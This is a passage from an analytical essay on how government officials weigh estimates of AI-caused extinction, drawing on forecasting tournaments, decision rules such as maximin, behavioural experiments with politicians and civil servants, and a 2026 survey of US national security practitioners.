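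The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting political and economic events over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

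Rose Hadshar and the institute published the AI results, in which extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a wider spread than the gap between the two medians.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that months of argument in the tournament did little to change either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they ran little risk of being embarrassed by events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put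 the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because when well-informed people study the same question for months and still differ more than a hundredfold, something other than evidence is producing much of the difference.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI had progressed faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. The table shows the extinction forecasts alongside this record. Its middle two rows cover only people who answered a later survey,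 so the first of them differs from the full medians.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among people who answered the later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AI can replace human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Average probability given to four AI results that came true | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, reviewed more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. Experts had done better, but they were also sometimes very wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the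 Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several 2025 tests were close to the actual results, with one clear underestimate, in cybersecurity.

Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if officials trusted any of these estimates, it should be the superforecasters'. The record since then makes that advice hard to defend on questions about AI progress, but it doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The four results in the table all depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who did well on those questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

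The two groups also disagreed about more than the speed of AI progress. In the later survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.225 to 1 percent when told to assume that AI could replace human labour by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, so their figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. A superforecaster who admits to having been wrong about the speed of AI therefore has a reason to multiply a very low estimate by four or five, but the result is still below the experts' original estimate. The rest of the gap concerns what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, which no benchmark has tested.

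Experts also think the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. Superforecasters on the same panel aren't complacent about AI in general. Their median estimate was 70 percent for an AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62 percent.

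Officials need to check what each number refers to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet in their introduction they give the tournament's estimate of extinction as roughly 3 percent, which was the median among the tournament's experts, and leave out the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

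### Whether 10 percent is a remote risk

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent is saying that the disaster is fairly likely and that officials should respond accordingly. Ten percent is only a little less than the chance of tossing three heads in a row, which would astonish nobody. Cheney, by contrast, asked officials to treat a 1 percent risk as a certainty. Critics often discuss extinction warnings as if they all concerned a tiny chance of an enormous harm, though only some of them do.

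An official who calls the risk remote has therefore already rejected the 10 percent estimate. There may be good reasons to reject it, but the psychology of overreaction isn't one of them. Zeckhauser and Sunstein's argument applies only to remote dangers, so a critic who uses it against AI warnings must first show that the probability is low, which is most of what is in dispute.

Rejecting the estimate also takes a lot of confidence. Suppose an official thinks that either the worried experts' 10 percent figure or the superforecasters' 0.4 percent is correct. If the official gives the higher figure a 1 in 16 chance, the overall probability is 1 percent (10 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 15/16). To put the risk below 1 percent, the official must be about 94 percent sure that the higher figure is wrong.

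Narayanan and Kapoor would object to averaging the two figures, and they have a point. If every published number gets some weight, anyone can raise the average by publishing a higher one. An official has to weight each estimate by the reasons behind it. But that requires reading arguments about AI, and an official who dismisses every estimate as a guess won't read them.

### Policies that need no agreement on the odds

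For some decisions the size of the probability hardly matters. By the same test as for the one percent doctrine, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction is worth taking if it does less harm than

0.1 × p × L

Here p is the probability of extinction and L is the loss. If L is 8 billion deaths, this ceiling is 3.2 million deaths when p is 0.4 percent and 80 million, or 25 times as many, when p is 10 percent. A measure that does less harm than the lower ceiling passes on both estimates, and one that does more harm than the higher ceiling fails on both, so officials need to settle their disagreement about p only for measures in between.

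The lower ceiling is already very high. At $1 million a life, far less than American regulators use, 3.2 million lives come to $3.2 trillion, which would pay for a great deal of testing and research. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned similarly. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the odds, but both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide extra money or researchers among threats to humanity. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing a $50 billion budget from scratch, in the survey after the tournament.

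All of this assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. Few laws could guarantee that, and a smaller reduction lowers the ceiling proportionally.

| Share of the risk removed | Ceiling if p is 0.4% | Ceiling if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.2 million deaths | 80 million deaths |
| One thousandth | 32,000 deaths | 800,000 deaths |
| One millionth | 32 deaths | 800 deaths |

The ceiling rises 25-fold from the left column to the right, but 1,000-fold from the bottom row to the middle one. An official who spends a whole meeting on whether extinction has a 0.4 or a 10 percent chance may be arguing about the smaller uncertainty. It can also be unclear whether a measure reduces the risk at all. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that confining powerful AI to a few companies could backfire, no estimate of p would justify that policy, and a higher p would make it worse.

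The range from 0.4 to 10 percent also excludes some people's views. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would accept harm equivalent to at most 800 deaths to reduce that risk by a tenth. People at the other extreme count everyone who might ever live if humanity survived. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. If L is infinite, the ceiling is infinite for any p above zero, so an official who accepted this reasoning would be ignoring probability as completely as someone in a panic.

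### When the worst case can decide

The obvious alternative for officials who think they have no usable probability is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argues that it is usually a terrible rule for regulators, because avoiding every worst case would make people much worse off. He makes an exception when the odds are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and playing safe sacrifices little (Rawls's conditions), provided the precaution doesn't create a new catastrophe. He also supports eliminating some worst cases that are likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the cost, but an official who decides on that basis is still using probabilities.

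Like Cheney's rule, maximin faces the objection that every option has a worst case. Leaving AI companies alone might end in extinction, but a worldwide ban might start a war with a country that refuses to comply. Sunstein replies that officials should compare the worst cases and avoid the worst of them. If a precaution carries a catastrophic risk comparable to the danger it prevents, maximin no longer gives a reason to adopt it. He adds that comparing worst cases leaves out what he calls miracles, benefits of new technology as large and as hard to predict as the disasters.

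His reply works better for a ban than for the measures officials usually consider. A testing law might reduce the risk of extinction, but it wouldn't make extinction impossible. The worst outcome is the same with or without the law, so maximin gives no reason to pass it. Taken literally, the rule can favour only measures that eliminate the danger, and those are the most expensive and the most likely to have terrible worst cases of their own. To defend anything more modest, an official has to argue that it makes extinction less likely, which requires thinking about probability.

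One version of the rule, maxmin expected utility, allows this. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* describes how it works. The official lists every probability that seems plausible, works out how each option would do on average under the least favourable one, and picks the option that does best. With a range from 0.4 to 10 percent, the official would judge a testing law as if the risk were 10 percent. A law that removed a tenth of that risk would be justified if it did less harm than 80 million deaths. The essay treats this as the logic behind Cheney's one percent doctrine, but the rule is milder than the doctrine. If the highest plausible probability had been 1 percent, Cheney would have had to respond to a 1 percent risk, not to a certainty.

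The rule makes the response depend entirely on the top of the range. The essay warns that a hostile government could exploit this by planting cheap rumours and letting its opponent pay for the response. It also predicts that analysts would gain influence by imagining the most catastrophic scenario that colleagues can't rule out. With AI, a campaigner could raise the top of the range by publishing a higher estimate of extinction risk, and a company could do the same for the danger of falling behind China. An official who follows the rule would still need a way to tell which of those estimates was plausible.

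## Whether officials show the biases found in other people

The first two views rely on experiments with students, householders and other members of the public. Officials have won elections or competitive jobs, and many have spent years making decisions that involve risk. If this selection and experience protected them from the usual errors, neither bias would explain much about how they respond to extinction warnings.

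The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments that gave political elites and ordinary people the same task. According to Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, the effects usually did not differ significantly between the two groups in size or direction. Gaps were more common in political attitudes, largely because the elites were older, better educated and more often male. This is some reason to expect officials to behave like everybody else, but samples of officials are usually small and can easily miss a real difference.

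### Gains, losses and sunk costs

For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2018), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the department that then ran Britain's foreign aid. The staff read about a disease expected to infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. The first would save 4,000 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half of the staff read a version that described the same outcomes as deaths, with 8,000 people dying under the first treatment. The second treatment was chosen by 22 percent of staff when the outcomes were described as lives saved and by 65 percent when they were described as deaths.

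Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put a similar question to 154 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to 1,557 citizens. US county emergency managers, who plan for floods, fires and other local disasters, answered a survey question about a flood threatening 100 houses. Vis and Stolwijk offered 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students a choice between a sure amount and a lottery. The table shows how much more often people gambled when the choice was about losses.

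| Officials | Increase among officials | Increase in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel | 39 points | 35 points (citizens) |
| World Bank and UK aid staff | 43 points | 50 points (students in the original 1981 experiment) |
| US county emergency managers | 47 points | No comparison group |
| Dutch local politicians | 17 points | 33 points (students) |

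Only the Dutch politicians were much less affected than their comparison group. The emergency managers routinely work with uncertain forecasts, but 89 percent of them still gambled when the flood plan was described in terms of houses lost, compared with 42 percent when it was described in terms of houses saved. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, had already concluded from a test of elected politicians that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. So an adviser should expect officials to be more willing to risk going without an AI testing law when the law is presented as a certain loss of growth than when it is presented as a way to save lives.

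How a risk is described may also affect which kind of policy officials prefer. *The effect of psychological bias on public officials' attitudes* (Liu, Qin and Zhang, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,024 Chinese officials. Those who read about a risk in negative terms were more reluctant to carry out indirect policies, which rely on other organisations, than direct ones.

Sheffer and colleagues concluded that, compared with other people, politicians are "as or more subject" to common errors. One of their examples is putting more money into a failing project because of what has already been spent. They asked 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens whether to put another $100 million into a $500 million loan programme that had returned less than promised. Among the politicians, 84 percent chose to continue, compared with 71 percent of the citizens.

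The details in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* make this look less like a mistake. Participants read that the department in charge projected it would recover all the new money and the existing shortfall. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to vote yes. If past losses were driving the decision, a larger loss should also have raised support. Among politicians, support was 86 percent when the programme was $50 million short and 81 percent when it was $200 million short, a difference that could be due to chance. The politicians may have trusted the department's projection more than the citizens did.

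### Response to the odds

A framing test keeps the odds the same in both versions, so it can't show whether officials pay attention to those odds. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, observed that political researchers had studied gains and losses far more than how people respond to likelihood.

*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) is an exception. Dutch members of parliament chose between gambles, some with real rewards and some about imaginary political decisions. Their choices departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people's do. According to Vis and Stolwijk, they were also less likely to overweight very small chances. *How politicians make decisions under risk* similarly reports that politicians departed from rational choice,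 but less than students did.

If this finding carried over to AI, politicians would overweight a 1 percent chance of extinction less than the weighting curve suggests. But the sample was necessarily small, since the Dutch parliament has only 225 seats, and gambles over money or votes are unlikely to frighten people as a risk of extinction might.

The emergency managers considered a scenario closer to a real danger. The researchers told 243 of them the chance of a destructive flood if they did not act at once. Half were told 10 percent and half 90 percent. The researchers wrote the chance either as a frequency (such as "1 out of every 10") or as a decimal (such as 0.1). The managers then rated how acceptable that chance of loss was on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many chose "not at all acceptable".

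| How the chance was written | 10 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Over 30% | 41% |
| Decimal | Under 15% | 20% |

Making the flood nine times as likely raised these shares by roughly a third, while writing the same chance as a frequency instead of a decimal doubled them. More managers found a chance written as "1 in 10" completely unacceptable than one written as "0.9".

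These shares count only the most extreme answer, and the managers did pay attention to probability elsewhere. They were more willing to activate a costly emergency plan when the chance was 90 percent. But their answers also depended on how the chance was written. At 10 percent, 68 percent of managers were likely to activate the plan if they read "1 out of every 10", compared with 43 percent if they read 0.1. Some managers may have taken 0.1 to mean 0.1 percent. That would be a misreading rather than an effect of fear, and a minister could misread a briefing on AI in the same way.

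### The size of the harm

To judge expected loss, officials must also respond to scale. Vis and Stolwijk asked half of the Dutch politicians in their study about 23 people causing a nuisance in their municipality and the other half about 53, which would be a record for a place that size. The politicians rated the two problems as equally important, at 4.9 and 4.8 out of 6, and gave them the same budget. Students who imagined being councillors thought the larger problem slightly more important and gave it more money, though the gap between students and politicians was small. When asked directly, the politicians said the number should affect the budget, but they hadn't applied this principle when each of them saw only one number.

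Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024) found a milder version of this among US federal employees. According to the government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), 191 employees from 22 agencies took part, about 13 percent of those invited. The employees stated the most they would pay for imaginary programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of result they produced.

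When a programme had 10 percent more impact, the employees would pay about 3.3 percent more for it, and members of the public only 2.1 percent more. If the relationship held for much larger differences, the employees would give a programme with ten times the impact about twice as much money (10^0.33 = 2.1). Toma and Bell then showed programmes side by side, or combined the different kinds of impact into a single number, which raised the employees' figure from 3.3 to 5.3 percent. On the same assumption, the programme with ten times the impact would then get about 3.4 times the money.

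The employees did better than the public, but the amount they would spend still rose far less than in proportion to the harm. Officials like them could agree that extinction would be incomparably worse than a flood but still be willing to spend only a few times as much to prevent it. The results with the aids suggest that much of the difficulty comes from judging a number on its own, as it did in the experiments on chemical plants.

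### Detailed stories and frightening events

Vis and Stolwijk also described a woman called Vera who fitted the stereotype of a feminist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank employee, a feminist activist, or both. 72 percent of the politicians ranked "both" above at least one of the single descriptions. That is a mistake, since anyone who fits both descriptions also fits each one. Students made it slightly more often.

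The politicians made a similar mistake about disasters. One group estimated the chance of an earthquake in Groningen, a Dutch province known for earthquakes, and another estimated the chance of any natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. The first group gave the higher estimate, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Officials may likewise judge a detailed story in which AI kills everyone with an engineered virus to be more likely than AI causing extinction by any route.

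The most frightening example, a terrorist attack, did not have this effect. Politicians estimated the chance that their municipality would make the headlines of every major newspaper in the following year, but half of them were asked only about headlines caused by a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday. A man had driven into a crowd in Apeldoorn on the same holiday in 2009, when it was Queen's Day. The politicians thought headlines from an attack were less likely than headlines for any reason, as logic requires. Students did the same, so the question may have been a poor test.

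Politicians gave lower estimates than students for both the earthquake and the wider range of natural disasters. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that politicians may generally think danger is less likely. This is a small piece of evidence that officials discount disasters rather than exaggerate them.

Vis and Stolwijk designed three further tests to detect availability bias and found none in either group. These tests changed the order of questions about budgets or added an extra policy to choose from. But they didn't measure whether officials who can remember a disaster think another one is more likely, which is the kind of availability that matters most for AI.

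### Unknown odds

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, studied how policymakers react when the odds are unknown. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. Forty-three were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities. Each person bet on the colour of a ball and chose which of two urns it would come from. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A correct bet was worth €50, though only about one person in 50 would play for real money.

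Among the policymakers, 57.5 percent chose the urn with known odds, 27.5 percent had no preference, and 15 percent chose the urn with the unknown mixture. Among 189 university students, 70 percent preferred the known odds. Everyone could choose which colour to bet on, so they had no reason to expect worse luck with the unknown urn. Avoiding it anyway is called ambiguity aversion. Someone following maxmin expected utility would judge every option by its least favourable plausible odds, and so would always choose the known urn. That rule fits the choices of a little more than half of these policymakers.

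Berger and Bosetti also offered an urn that one expert said held only red balls and another said held only black balls. Both experts had excellent records. Given a choice between this urn and the one with known odds, 51 percent of policymakers chose the known odds and 20 percent chose the disputed urn. Among students, 62 percent chose the known odds. A minister who hears one expert predict extinction and another dismiss it is in a similar position, and these results suggest that ministers would differ widely in how much the disagreement bothered them.

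Berger and Bosetti think ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, can be a rational response to missing information. They disagree with economists who regard it as a mistake in arithmetic, because policymakers who were better with numbers handled a simple two-stage lottery more accurately but were just as likely to care whether the odds were known. They also point out that ambiguity aversion supports deeper cuts in emissions when experts disagree about the chance of a climate catastrophe.

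Ambiguity aversion could push officials in either direction on AI. Those who see rapid development as the greater unknown would favor extra precautions, while those who worry more about the unknown effects of new rules would prefer to leave the industry alone. The urn experiments also offered a prize at roughly even odds, which is very different from a small and disputed chance of losing everything. In the insurance experiments by Schade and colleagues, vague odds made people more willing to pay for protection, but the participants weren't officials.

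### Experience, accountability and discussion

Vis and Stolwijk found no sign that politicians who had served longer were less prone to these errors, or that those who were their party's spokesperson on public order did better on the nuisance question. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. They also cite a review of 18 behavioural traits that could affect political decisions, which found differences between experienced and inexperienced people in only six.

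An official's job can change which mistakes they fear. In most experiments, people regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting than if they let it happen. Emergency managers showed the opposite pattern. When 133 of them compared the two errors, 70 percent said they would dislike failing to act before a flood more than preparing for a flood that never came, and 17 percent said the opposite. Of those who imagined failing to act, 27 percent said they would be extremely worried about keeping their jobs, compared with 3 percent of those who imagined the false alarm.

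This fits the view that incentives matter more than bias. Emergency managers are employed to prepare for disasters, and people blame them when a flood catches a county by surprise. With AI, most ministers probably have more reason to fear raising a false alarm than being unprepared. Governments that want officials to take extinction warnings seriously might therefore achieve more by making someone responsible for dealing with the danger than by teaching everyone about bias.

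Emergency managers also follow their neighbours. When told that nearby counties were activating a costly plan for a likely flood, 51 percent said they would very likely do the same. When told that the neighbours were not activating it, only 14 percent said they would very likely activate the plan, even though the forecast was identical. Copying can be sensible, because the neighbours may know something the managers don't. But if governments copied one another on AI, a dozen could adopt the same policy based on one government's judgment.

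Accountability made little difference to politicians' average choices in experiments by Sheffer and colleagues. The researchers told some politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote on the loan programme. Support was 81 percent among these politicians and 86 percent among the rest, which is not a significant difference. In the disease question, politicians under more pressure to answer for their choice also gambled about as often as the others. Accountability might still have made politicians less sensitive to wording, which these comparisons don't test.

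Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion helps. They first had staff read a small table of results and say what it showed, a task adapted from Kahan's work on group loyalty. Anyone who looked at only part of the table would get the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, 65 percent answered correctly, but when the same numbers were about the minimum wage and the incomes of the poor, 45 percent did, which is worse than guessing.

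Part of that difference may arise because the story about wages was longer and more complicated. But the errors also varied with people's politics. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to see that incomes had fallen after a rise in the minimum wage. Staff who most favoured unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to see that incomes had risen. Politics had no such effect on how they read the skin cream results. Economists were more accurate overall, but their training didn't significantly narrow the gap between the two topics.

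At a staff retreat, 81 of the British department's economists answered similar questions alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table question rose by 12 percent, perhaps only because it was their second attempt. The effect of counting deaths instead of lives saved did not shrink. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion works when there is a right answer that one person can point out to another. If so, discussion may not correct officials' estimates of the probability of extinction, because no adviser can show which figure is right.

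Briscese and List found in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that policymakers had been too optimistic about a widely used programme and adjusted their views after seeing a large field experiment in which it didn't work. Officials can't correct their views on the risk of human extinction this way, because nobody can run a field experiment on it.

### The missing experiment

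None of these studies tested probability neglect, because none varied both the odds and how frightening the outcome sounded. They asked officials about disease, floods, earthquakes and terrorism, but not about a catastrophe without precedent, and the lowest chance of disaster in the forecasts officials read was 10 percent. Claims that probability neglect or a lack of precedent distorts officials' views of AI therefore still depend on experiments with people who are not officials.

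Researchers could test officials directly with six versions of one briefing. Each official would read that a panel of experts puts the chance of AI killing nearly everyone by 2050 at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Half would read only that sentence, and the other half would also read a description of families dying at home and hospitals filling with bodies. The plain and detailed versions should give the same cause for the disaster, because extra detail about how it happens might make it seem more likely, as it did with Vera. Each official should see only one version, since someone who saw two figures would know that the answers were supposed to differ.

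It would be better to ask officials for the highest cost they would accept for a measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk than to ask only whether they support a testing law. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction already means 8 million expected deaths, so an official who had thought carefully about the odds might support the law in all six versions and seem to be ignoring the odds. At $1 million a life, the measure is worth up to $800 million if the risk is 0.1 percent, $8 billion if it is 1 percent and $80 billion if it is 10 percent. Unlike the students in the arsenic experiment, officials should be free to write any amount.

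The main theories predict different increases in that amount between the 0.1 percent and 10 percent versions.

| What officials do | Increase with plain wording | Increase with vivid wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follow expected loss | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Follow Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve | About 20-fold | About 20-fold |
| Neglect probability when frightened | Substantial | Little or none |
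| Consider only the worst outcome | None | None |

The 20-fold figure extends the curve well below the probabilities it was fitted to, so only a large departure from it would mean much.

Officials should also give their own estimate of the risk. Someone who reads 10 percent, believes 0.01 percent and offers very little money has rejected the briefing rather than neglected probability. They may distrust the experts or find the disaster too hard to imagine. To help separate these reasons, the researchers could give other officials the same odds for a severe pandemic, which has precedents. If officials doubted that figure just as much, the lack of a precedent would be a poor explanation for their doubts about AI. Telling some officials that their answers would be published under their names would show whether incentives change what they are willing to say.

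The hardest part would be finding enough officials. If researchers counted how many officials accept a cost above $8 billion, they would need about 190 in each group, or more than 1,100 for the six versions, to detect a 20-point drop in the effect of probability when the wording is vivid. Sheffer and colleagues began interviews with 410 politicians across three countries in their larger round. Banuri and colleagues got answers from more than twice the required number of staff at two organisations, so researchers could probably start with civil servants.

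## What officials say about the odds of AI catastrophe

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people in American national security how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, conducted the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The funder has published a statement calling for a ban on AI far more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

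Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the confidential survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and White House staff. Most of the others were academics and technical experts who work closely with the government.

### The odds they gave

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, but few were close to the median because they clustered towards the two ends. The insurance experiments found a similar split between people who ignored a small risk and people who paid far too much to avoid it. In this survey, however, few people ignored the danger, since 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more.

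Respondents thought mass death was much less likely. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey, reports that 40 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent, closer to the superforecasters' median than to the AI experts'.

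A respondent who sees a 33 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 1 percent chance of extinction must believe that people would have about a 97 percent chance of avoiding extinction even after losing control. Many researchers who warn of extinction would find that far too optimistic. Some respondents may have pictured a limited failure, such as a program that keeps running after its owners try to stop it. The question format may also have affected their answers. They could enter any number for loss of control, but for deaths they chose from a list of ranges, and a list that includes very small probabilities can make small answers seem normal.

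Extinction should get a lower figure than a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, because most such catastrophes would leave billions alive. But officials' figures for extinction might also be low because they discount what has never happened. The Second World War and the 1918 flu each killed more than 10 million people, whereas nothing has ever killed everyone. The survey can't show how much of the difference comes from this discounting.

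### The odds they would accept

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. The most common answer, from 35 percent of respondents, was less than 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. Twenty-four percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

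If a catastrophe means 10 million deaths, a 20 percent risk means 2 million expected deaths. Even a 1 percent limit would allow 100,000, so people who chose a lower limit weren't necessarily panicking. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, and most such accidents would kill few people, if any.

The survey's best-known result comes from comparing each person's estimate of the risk with their own limit. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

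| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The headline figure of 61 percent combines the first two rows and represents 34 people, about three in ten of those who took part. Even if the 56 had been a random sample of national security officials, the true share could easily be between 48 and 73 percent.

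The ranges also make the result less precise. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5 percent and would accept 4 percent counts towards the 61 percent, even though their estimate is below their limit, because both answers fall between 1 and 5 percent. The firmer finding is that 45 percent of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. That is not a majority, although a heading in the report's appendix claims that most experts placed the risk above their own threshold.

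The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity was even less precise. It gave the 61 percent figure without mentioning that it covered only 56 people, and it misreported the median probability of 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape human control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen within ten years, which does not fit a median estimate of 33 percent. Ministers usually see a summary rather than the full report, so they may get the odds wrong before any bias of their own affects their judgment.

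The two answers are also not directly comparable. The estimate covered a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, while the limit concerned the risk worth taking for AI leadership. Suppose a respondent would accept a 1 percent risk, and expects a 5 percent risk if the United States leads in AI and 4.5 percent if China does. American leadership adds only half a percentage point, which is within the respondent's limit. The respondent could support it without contradiction and would still appear in the table's first row.

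### How the four explanations fit

A quarter of respondents would accept a 5 percent or higher risk of catastrophe, whereas officials fixated on a vivid worst case can be expected to refuse almost any risk of it. Asked to choose between the speed of AI development and safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 29 percent favoured speed and 32 percent favoured safety, including only 12 percent who strongly prioritised it. These answers count against the idea that fear has taken over national security officials. The survey doesn't test probability neglect, because the researchers never varied the odds to see whether people's answers changed.

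Estimates such as a 33 percent chance of losing control of AI, or a 10 percent chance of 10 million deaths, also count against the view that officials dismiss disasters they have never seen. That view could still be right about officials who pay less attention to AI.

Half of the respondents are missing from the headline comparison, and a quarter wouldn't name an acceptable risk. This may reflect some distrust of the numbers, but an official who wouldn't name an acceptable risk might still be willing to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They might feel unable to say how many lives AI leadership is worth.

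If incentives hold officials back, they should express more concern in a confidential survey than their public conduct suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks it found something like this, and says that strong support for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it. The evidence is thin, however, because the institute's figure of 93 percent support comes from the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, and concerns standards for AI-related cyber risks.

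### Judgment and action

In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, call a "gap between judgment and action" the report's underlying finding. They think the national security community has largely judged AI correctly but its institutions have failed to act on that judgment. Some respondents similarly wrote that the government has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent of respondents chose speed of response.

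Official policy looks very different from the survey responses. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had worked at the Pentagon, but they may not have written its strategy, and those who have left government can no longer change it.

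Part of the gap is also between respondents' own opinions. Although 61 percent put the risk at or above what they would accept, only 32 percent favoured safety over speed. The two percentages cover different groups, so some of the mismatch may come from who answered. Support was much higher for particular safeguards. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 74 percent gave model testing one of the top two scores for effectiveness against catastrophic risks. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

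Many respondents may not have noticed that their estimate exceeded their limit, since the researchers made that comparison. A follow-up could show people both answers and ask what the government should do. Some would probably call for stricter rules, but others might raise their limit or lower their estimate. Only the first group would clearly fit Shanahan and Reiner's account.

### Who answered

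The institute recruited people through its professional networks, then through recommendations from those recruits. As a result, 93 percent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. If the same is true of officials, a typical minister would give lower odds than these respondents did.

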